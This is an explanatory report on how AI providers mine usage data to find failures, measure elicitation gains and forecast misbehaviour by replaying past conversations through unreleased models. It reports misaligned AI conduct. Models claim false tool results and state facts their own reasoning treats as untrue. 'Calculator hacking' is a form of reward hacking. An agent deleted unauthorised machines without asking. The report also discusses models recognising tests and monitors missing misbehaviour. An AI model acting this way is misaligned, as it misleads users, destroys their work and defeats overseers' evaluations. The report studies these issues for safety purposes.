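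Token counts are also biased, because some tasks need far more text than others. Explanations are the most common result in Claude chat and Cowork, at 17% of conversations. But among work conversations, a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median number of tokens, while building an app uses more than three times the median. An agent that reads the same files twice also adds tokens without helping the customer more.

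Intermediaries can see where customers go when they leave a provider. A provider that sees only its own requests fall can't tell whether its customers moved to a rival or stopped needing a model. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, can track which models developers choose for which tasks and how they react to prices and new releases. Over one year, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of its traffic at some point. OpenRouter's traffic doesn't represent the whole market, because it excludes companies that buy directly from a provider, and developers who use an intermediary may switch more readily than others.

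### Finding failures from users' reactions

Studies that count tasks seldom show whether the model did them well, because they record a conversation in much the same way whether the answer was right or wrong. OpenAI has tried to find failures by looking for conversations in which the user becomes less happy.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to judge past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The model looks for a decline in the user's mood, then checks whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused it. If it finds a fault, it explains the problem, quotes the evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user. Models then group the faults to identify common types.

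The judge can identify failures without being told which ones to look for. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't make clear whether this meant some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake only became clear when the user ran the code and complained that the data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. No single reply was wrong, so a test that graded replies one at a time might well have passed them all.

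Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Checking these conversations is therefore more likely to turn up violations than checking a random sample, but the ratio doesn't show how common violations are. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. A reviewer who read only the conversations in which the mood worsened would find no violation in 98 out of 100, and would miss about nine-tenths of all violations because the other group is so much larger.

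Some of the missed failures could be serious. A user who gets flattering but bad advice may leave happy, and so may someone who never learns that an answer was false. OpenAI's judges caught some problems that users seemed not to notice, but only in conversations that had already gone badly for some reason. The method also depends on users responding, so it would find little in automated API traffic, where a program may send one request and never react to the reply.

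The link between users' mood and violations does not show that one caused the other. People who ask about a breakup or an illness may become more upset whatever the model says, and their conversations may also be harder for the model to handle. A judge may also be more likely to report a violation after identifying an angry user. This is a particular concern because Anthropic has found that a model asked to name what Claude did wrong will always name something.

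Sheahan reports two checks that partly answer this worry. The first compared several versions of ChatGPT. Using only the conversations, the judges found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had more tone problems, which matched public complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. They also found that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5, which matched OpenAI's internal tests. This is decent evidence that the judges respond to real differences, although OpenAI already knew about them.

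For the second check, OpenAI built a test set of harmless and faulty conversations, and human experts rated how serious each fault was. GPT-5 found more of the faults than the older models o3 and o1, with fewer false alarms, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'. The test set deliberately contained a much higher share of faults than normal traffic, so a judge that does well on it could still produce mostly false alarms in real use.

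The search can therefore supply examples of unexpected failures, but it is a poor way to measure how often they happen. (OpenAI has a separate method for forecasting failure rates before release, which replays past conversations through a new model.)

### What companies do with the findings

Providers could use these findings most directly to choose better tests. If many users lose data to macros that do too much, a provider can write a test in which the right response is to ask a question first. Sheahan says the findings "can be used" to reveal gaps in the Model Spec and in research, to motivate safety work and to decide which cases to escalate, but she does not describe a specific change that OpenAI made as a result. She says OpenAI uses sentiment only to guide the search and does not train models to improve it. Training a model to improve users' sentiment could teach it to flatter them.

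Anthropic says it changed its research methods because long sessions with agents made chat transcripts an incomplete record of how people use AI. It began to sample continuously and to label what each conversation produced. It also surveyed users, because logs do not show what people think of AI at work. When it linked about 9,700 survey responses to usage data, it found a mismatch between people's jobs and the tasks in its logs. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions, apparently because managers use Claude for other things. A sales team that inferred its customers' jobs from their requests would miss most of the managers.

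The clearest hint that usage data shaped a product decision comes from Codex. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2 June 2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% were knowledge workers other than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast. On the same day, OpenAI launched Codex tools for people in other kinds of jobs, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Launches New Codex Tools For Non-Developers*. OpenAI may have built the tools in response to this growth, but it is just as possible that it planned them first and then picked statistics that would help sell them.

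Later figures are even more clearly useful for planning. OpenAI reported that the number of weekly Codex users in legal jobs at enterprise customers grew 108-fold between February and June, compared with 41-fold in sales. Growth this fast usually means that the starting number was tiny. It would still interest anyone who sells software to lawyers, and OpenAI had the data before they did.

### Who checks the figures

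Companies decide which of these numbers to publish, and outsiders cannot compare them with the underlying conversations. Ana Maria Constantin of The Next Web noted in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026) that every figure about Codex came from the company that sells it. The Codex paper discloses that two of its outside academics, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI.

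In August 2026, MIT Technology Review published Eileen Guo's article *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which has collected 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 users agreed to share. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and involve 52 models.

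The Observatory's researchers applied Anthropic's work-focused selection method to their own collection and found that it would remove 48% of the conversations. According to MINT Research's summary, sexual content appeared in 16.7% of the removed conversations, compared with 2.4% in Anthropic's analysis. Harassment and hate appeared in 27.5%, compared with 5.66%. A policymaker who relied on reports based on this method would see much less of the use most likely to cause harm.

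The method suits a study of work, and the January and June editions of the Economic Index do count personal use, so the 48% does not mean that Anthropic hides half of its traffic. The Observatory's collection is also far from typical, because it joins seven datasets whose contributors chose to share their chats, and people may hold back the most sensitive ones. The 48% shows how much a selection rule can change the results, but the rule could remove a quite different share of Claude's own traffic. Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow the specific questions of its research teams and that independent research matters. OpenAI did not respond.

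Other researchers have found similar gaps. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) criticises reports by OpenAI and Anthropic for not mentioning erotic conversations, though it acknowledges that the companies may have put them in a broader category. In *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (2026), Balayn, Rao and colleagues reviewed 111 documents from major AI developers. The documents described what people might do with AI more often than what they actually did, rarely included where or when people used it, and often contained general conclusions that the data could not support. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, so some of this criticism comes from within the industry.

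Researchers can get usage data from users instead of from AI companies. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses more than 1.1 million ChatGPT and Gemini prompts from July to October 2025, supplied by 2,626 people in the United States who volunteered through a research firm and were paid. Panels like this can show personal use across rival products, which no provider can see. They are much less likely to capture business API traffic, because employees usually have no right to donate it. The people who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse.

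Other proposals would put duties on the companies. Balayn and colleagues cite calls for regular transparency reports like those that social media platforms publish, and point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers some access to platforms' data. The policy writer Anton Leicht wants AI developers to share detailed usage data with government statistical agencies, according to MINT Research. A transparency report would still let the company choose the sample and label the conversations. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers had a similar limit because Anthropic ran the analysis itself. To check a figure such as the 75% automation rate, an auditor would need to draw a fresh sample of API records and label it independently. The auditor would then have to read customers' requests or trust another model to read them.

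## What customers' methods reveal about a model's capabilities

Customers' requests can show how to get more out of a model, as well as what people want from it. Suppose the supplier of the law firm's contract tool finds that the model misses half as many risky clauses when asked to list every defined term in the contract first. The provider tested the same model before release, but its testers never asked for the list.

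Elicitation means using prompts, tools, examples or surrounding software to get a model to show what it can do. Poor elicitation can hide an ability because a language model learns to predict how a text continues, and an ambiguous prompt could be the start of many texts. The model may continue one in which nobody does the task well.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) showed that a different prompt can reveal ability that an earlier test missed. Reynolds and McDonell had GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, translate French into English. They scored the results on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. With OpenAI's prompt, one version of the model scored 18.7 with no solved examples and 27.9 with ten. When they dropped the examples and wrote only "French:", the sentence and "English:", the score rose to 33.3,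 so the model could evidently translate at that level all along. Adding one solved example to the simple prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because GPT-3 treated the example as part of the same story. This was only one task, but they ran every prompt themselves on the same model.

A good result tells a tester more about a model's capabilities than a bad one does. In July 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reminded GPT-3 users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Testers still have this problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that giving models more computing time per task produced only weak gains on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. The models may have lacked the knowledge, but the paper also suggests that the automatic grader may have missed improvements, or that the software around the models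 may not have suited the task.

### Step-by-step answers, from game players to research papers

Asking a model to work through a problem in steps is the best-known method that users found before researchers published it. GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic when it had to give an answer at once. In 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, discovered that a character in the game did better at it if they made the character explain its working. Gwern's bibliography, the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, lists anonymous posts about this on the message board 4chan and tweets from 17 July 2020 by a user called KaryoKleptid.

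In *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* (2020), Zachary Robertson described using the game to get GPT-3 to add a list of numbers. He asked it to break the job into parts, then ran two copies, one to return the next number and the other to keep a running total. This worked for small sums but often failed on large ones. A reader who pasted in the opening question got nonsense. Robertson replied that the reader had probably given up too early, because Robertson himself had corrected the model as he went.

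Another commenter raised the more serious objection that the human in such demonstrations may be putting much of the solution into the prompt. If Robertson's corrections contained the solution, he had not uncovered an ability in GPT-3. One way to check is to write the prompt in advance and try it unchanged on many new problems, since the prompt can't contain answers to questions its writer has never seen. Academic papers later did this. Nye and colleagues published on "scratchpads" for intermediate steps in 2021, and in 2022 Wei and colleagues tested "chain of thought" prompts, which include a few examples of worked reasoning, on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems.

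The gamers in the 4chan story deserve credit for finding the trick in GPT-3. But the journalist Alex Reisner, who told the story in The Atlantic in April 2026, went too far when he summed up his argument by saying that the AI industry is "just copying a trick" that gamers invented. Gwern's list includes a paper from 2017, before GPT-3, on programs that solve algebra problems and explain the solution. Today's models also break work into steps without the user asking. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), wrote that models learn to do this by themselves when they are trained on problems with automatically checkable answers.

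### What a better method is worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a common scale. Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a coding test may mean quite different things, so they asked how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with the new method, and a model without the method would need C′ to reach that score, then

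$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

For example, Google trained two versions of its PaLM model on the same amount of text, one with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 540 billion. On a set of school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the smaller model's score by more than switching to the larger model did. Training computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters when the amount of text is fixed, so the gain from prompting was equivalent to training with roughly nine times (540/62) as much computation.

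Many of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed involve further training, but a customer can use the ones below without changing the model.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing needed per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give a few solved examples | over 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | up to 10 times as much |
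| Run an agent (LATS) that tries several solutions and learns from failed ones | over 10 on a coding benchmark | about 80 times as much |

GPT-3.5 with the agent software scored higher on the coding benchmark than the newer GPT-4 with only a basic prompt. A provider that tests its models only with basic prompts could therefore greatly underestimate what customers with good software can get from them.

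Across the methods, most gains were above 5 and some were above 20. These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from papers whose authors had reasons to choose flattering benchmarks. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM also had too little training for its size, which makes the gain from chain of thought look larger. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models. One also cannot multiply the gains from several methods to get their combined effect, because methods that help with the same task probably overlap.

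More recent work also finds large differences. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. The comparison covers only one model on one benchmark, but the gap is large enough to make a score hard to interpret when the elicitation effort isn't reported. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations by Gringras and Salahshoor, argues that a capability claim without the elicitation method describes only a test configuration.

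### Unused autonomy in Claude Code

A provider can look for unused capability in its own traffic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works without a human. It timed each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic concentrated on the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, because the most ambitious uses show up there. That length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

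The increase was smooth across model releases, but Anthropic would have expected a jump at each one if better models had caused all of it. It therefore inferred that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

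This is suggestive, but turn length is a poor measure of ability. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that is stuck can run for a long time. A smooth rise could also come from new models if users switched to them gradually. The staff figures don't hold the model fixed either, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic compares its results with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, that figure describes human working time under ideal conditions, so the gap between five hours and 45 minutes doesn't measure the overhang.

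Better evidence that people learn to get more from the tool comes from comparing new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. (People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.)

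The interruptions may be the most useful part of this record for elicitation. In 32% of them, by Claude's own classification, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. A provider could study what these users added to learn which facts or instructions the model needed to succeed.

### Two uses for the same discovery

A provider that learns of a customer's better method can use it to correct an assessment that was too low. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a provider may decide how to release a model based on a test the model failed. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 rules counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a danger threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at each of ten tasks passes none of them. If a customer's method triples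 its success rate on each task to 15%, it passes all ten, and the test result behind the provider's safety decision is no longer true.

The provider can also build the method into its own product. It could add "list the defined terms first" to a legal assistant's hidden instructions, or train the next model to do this without being told. Every user would then get better contract reviews, but the supplier that discovered the method would lose its advantage over firms that did no work to find it. It might also lose its advantage over the provider, if the provider sells a rival tool.

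A purpose limit could let a provider use a customer's method to correct its test results but not copy the method. The provider's safety staff would rerun the tests with the method and report only the revised score. This would be hard to enforce in a company where the same people test and improve models, because they can't easily forget a good method once they have read it.

None of the public cases above shows a provider learning a method from private API traffic. OpenAI might have noticed step-by-step prompting in the requests that AI Dungeon sent it, but anyone could read about the method on 4chan, on Twitter or in Robertson's post. Anthropic's autonomy study reports how people use agents but does not describe Anthropic adopting a customer's method. Whether OpenAI benefited from mathematicians' Codex sessions is in dispute. A provider that did learn this way would have little reason to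 announce it, and the customer would struggle to tell copying from independent discovery.

### Whether safety requires reading the traffic

Davidson and colleagues give the safety argument for analysing customer traffic. Since new methods keep appearing after a model's release, they recommend that developers test with the best methods available, treat the results as a lower bound and take precautions before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. It is hard to know how large this safety buffer should be, because the gains from such methods range from nothing to more than twentyfold depending on the task. They suggest that a developer that analyses API inputs and outputs might need a smaller buffer, because it could see risky methods emerging and restrict them.

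A provider receives the whole of a step-by-step prompt, but it sees only part of any method that runs partly in the customer's software. With majority voting, for instance, the software sends the same question perhaps 50 times and keeps the most common answer. The provider receives 50 identical requests and has to guess how the customer used the answers. If the customer has trained a separate model to choose the best answer, the provider may not see that model at all.

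Because Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one agent's session, it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls, and it could not tell whether the financial trades among them were real. It also excluded clusters with too few customers or tool calls, so a method that only one firm had discovered would not appear in the results. Anthropic's abuse searches with Clio have no such minimum, so they could find rarer methods, but they would still not show whether those methods worked.

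For ordinary capabilities, a provider could get better evidence by asking customers about their methods. In a partner programme, the contract-tool supplier could explain its method and share how often lawyers accepted the result, which API traffic doesn't show. The agreement could also say whether the provider may use the method in its own products. Where answers are easy to check, a bounty could work well. The provider would publish a set of test problems, pay for any method that raises the score, and hold some problems back to check that the method works on new ones. The difficulty with both approaches is price, because a company that earns millions from a method will not sell it for a $50,000 prize.

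Public reports of users' methods cost the provider nothing, and in 2020 they were enough. But many of today's best users, unlike the players of AI Dungeon, have businesses to protect, which gives them a reason to keep their methods private. Academic papers are also slow. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the median paper in the *Frontier Lag* audit of 4,766 evaluations was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Customer traffic is far more current and plentiful. One Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

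Someone who has found a way to get dangerous help from a model and wants to keep using it won't report it through any of the voluntary routes. The case for examining traffic is much stronger here, because the provider may have no other way to learn that its assessment was wrong. The case also covers less traffic. The provider can start with requests that its misuse classifiers flag and rerun its own tests with any method it finds there, without reading the law firm's contract reviews.

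## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

A provider can also use past traffic to test a model before anyone outside the company has used it. It takes a real conversation with an older model, removes the older model's last reply and has the new model write one instead. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether this method could forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release.

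Most tests before a release use prompts that people wrote for the test or picked because they were difficult. These prompts show how a model behaves in difficult cases, but not how often ordinary users will run into a fault. OpenAI's search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened covers ordinary use, but it can only find faults in models already in use.

### From an old chat to a forecast

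Call the unreleased model X and the older model Y. The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking.
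4. OpenAI adds any important new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind, and has a grader model count the cases.
5. If OpenAI releases X, it runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the counts with the forecast.

For a behaviour c, the paper writes r_c(X → Y) for the share of X's replies that show the behaviour when X continues conversations from Y. It writes r_c(X) for the share after X's release. The forecast is that the two will be about equal:

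$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y)$$

If GPT-5.4 continues 200,000 conversations people had with GPT-5.2, and the grader finds false claims of completed work in 500 of the new replies, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is 250 such replies per 100,000.

X writes only one reply per conversation, because the user's next message responded to Y's reply. The earlier replies are also Y's. The test could therefore miss a fault that builds up over several of X's own replies, although Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns.

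### What went into the test

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI first removed account links and identifying details. The conversations all came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the other three.

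The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Some involved content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to work in the background.

OpenAI compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used its existing "Challenging Prompts", real conversations selected because earlier models handled them badly. The other assumed each behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

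For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and its scoring method. It filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which came too late for OpenAI to use in its launch decision. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

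### How good the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Over the three releases, forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%). The difficult prompts got it right in seven (54%), all of which the simulation also got right.

Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts failed to predict concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed any of the prompts in that category, so the test could not register a change. This is a weakness of using a fixed set of prompts, but it also means that one category accounts for much of the gap between the difficult prompts and simulation. Only four of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4. Simulation predicted all four correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted two.

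Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from very accurate to badly wrong.

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
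|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been a valuable warning, because the rate tripled almost exactly as predicted. For the last three rows, OpenAI would have done better to assume no change.

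The registered test compared the methods across all 20 behaviours. If a method forecasts probability p and the grader finds K cases in N replies, its score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecast gets a high score if it gave the observed count a very low probability. Simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change assumption. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two-thirds of the time. The study therefore does not support the claim that simulation beats assuming no change.

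In this result, the large gain on lying about tools almost cancelled out the large loss on untrue facts. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit, and without it the two methods would have been nearly level.

Williams and colleagues emphasise that simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours simulation, because the no-change assumption is necessarily wrong by at least that factor for all 11. A company also doesn't know before a release which rates will change. In the paper's figures, eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and only five of those eight had the correct direction of change.

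Simulation scored better on average than the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this as a confirmed result because it corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made simulation look worse, and the paper reports the results before and after them. The p-value for the same comparison was 0.13 with the March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI had before the launch.

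### Calculator hacking and the largest error

Calculator hacking is a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. For example, a user who asks for the total cost of a loan might get the correct total but could believe that the model had looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the training was meant to teach.

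GPT-5.1's calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can reveal new faults. OpenAI had no test for it, and earlier models had not behaved this way in the conversations that GPT-5.1 continued. The researchers later ran their audit on GPT-5.1's simulated replies and found the fault, which shows that the audit would have caught it before the release. But this is a single case, and calculator hacking was the most common misbehaviour OpenAI measured in that model, so the audit might have missed a rarer fault.

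OpenAI got the frequency of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 wrong by a factor of 21, even though it knew about the problem. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference between the new replies and the real ones had to come from the simulated setting. Comparing GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users then showed the effect of using older conversations.

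The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live product perfectly, the worst error across all 20 behaviours would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem OpenAI has since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask in the future.

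Even a perfect copy would leave some error. The typical behaviour's rate varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's hidden instructions. A forecast based on last autumn's conversations may therefore be out of date by spring, and the researchers now think they should have used only the most recent traffic.

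The grading is another limitation. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and real replies, so if it consistently missed a certain kind of lie, the forecast and the outcome could agree while both were too low. A good match shows that OpenAI can predict its own measurements, but the predictions are useful only to the extent that those measurements are accurate.

### Whether models recognise the test

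A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 detected tests. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation was a test. Monitors also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any mention of how someone might grade or monitor it. An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

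| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

In the paper's strongest result, the separate copy recognised nearly all the conventional tests, but with real conversations it was about as likely to suspect a test whether the last reply was original or simulated. The conventional tests included programming problems, mathematics competitions and tests for scheming, and the copy recognised them largely from obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

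Suspicion was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use, which is odd if simulation gives the model extra clues. A commenter on the forum post for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that tool errors and files that change unexpectedly make models suspicious. If these surprises are more common in real use than in the simulation, they could explain the difference.

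The evidence is less clear for newer models that work as agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a simulation on coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also found that reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in the simulation and in real use.

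### Simulating the tools

Agents are difficult to replay because their work depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them and contact other services. By the time of the test, those files will have changed. OpenAI also can't safely give an untested model access to live systems, since it might do the damage the test is supposed to predict.

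OpenAI's solution is to have a second model simulate the tools. When the agent asks to open a file, the second model writes what the computer would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services.

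A judge model then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, about the rate expected from guessing. A stronger judge might still find differences. In the later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated session about 42% of the time.

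Real use has confirmed at least one of the simulation's warnings. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its simulation suggested that the model would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that monitoring of staff use found an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user had authorised the model to delete three remote machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

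The forecast was better for Astra. OpenAI had both models complete the same 54,218 staff tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed suspicion of a test, the reduction was about 57%, so expressed suspicion does not explain the result.

Some of the fall could also reflect cases that the monitor missed. OpenAI identified these cases by reading the models' reasoning, and its own tests found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than earlier models' to reveal misbehaviour. However, Astra did better in tests that checked its actions directly, so missed cases probably don't explain the whole fall.

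### How rare a fault a sample can catch

The size of the sample limits which faults OpenAI can find. If a fault occurs with probability p in each reply and OpenAI checks n independent replies, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If a fault occurs in three of every 100,000 replies on average, a sample of 100,000 replies has about a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of containing at least one case. This chance falls quickly for rarer faults.

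| Frequency of the fault | Chance of at least one case in 100,000 replies | Chance in 1 million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% |

OpenAI says that its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that United Nations University gives for ChatGPT, a fault in one reply in ten million would still happen about 250 times a day. If the fault were serious, such as detailed help with a weapon, the company would need to find it by some other method, such as having experts try to provoke it.

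One case is also not enough to estimate a rate. If samples contain three cases on average, about nine in ten will contain between one and six, so an estimate from a single sample could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The grader also has to recognise the case. When Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's real traffic for new faults, they assumed that their audit would catch any fault that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Calculator hacking is the only example that supports this assumption.

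OpenAI could find rarer faults by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the estimate. It would still miss faults that appear only when people use a new model in new ways, because past conversations don't include those uses.

### What this means for business customers

The main experiments excluded API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex traffic, as well as temporary chats and employees' conversations. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which the paper attributes to technical limits. The forecasts are therefore based on consumer-style chat without attached files. This is very different from the traffic of, for example, a law firm's contract tool that sends long agreements through the API with the same instructions every time.

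Some of the 20 behaviours would matter to the firm, especially falsely claiming to have finished work. But the rate measured in chat could be far higher or lower than the rate in the firm's tool. If the new model tends to skip the end of very long documents and then report that it has read everything, this might happen once in 100,000 ordinary chat replies but once in 50 contract reviews. The tests with Codex don't provide the rate for the firm's tool either, because they used OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI warns against treating them as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

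The provider could get better evidence without reading business traffic. The law firm's supplier could save a few thousand of its own requests, run them through the new model when it becomes available, and have lawyers compare the answers. This would test the accuracy of the reviews, which OpenAI's 20 behaviours do not cover. The comparison would usually happen after the release, but a provider can give selected customers early access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before launching that model.

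Replay also has commercial uses. OpenAI says the method could forecast any property of a deployed model, and a company could use the same conversations to find out which version gives better legal advice or keeps people talking longer. The safety case covers a much narrower use, which takes a random sample of a few hundred thousand conversations, counts specific faults, and doesn't require staff to study any customer's methods. A rule limiting the purposes of replay could allow this use and forbid others.

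### WildChat as a public substitute

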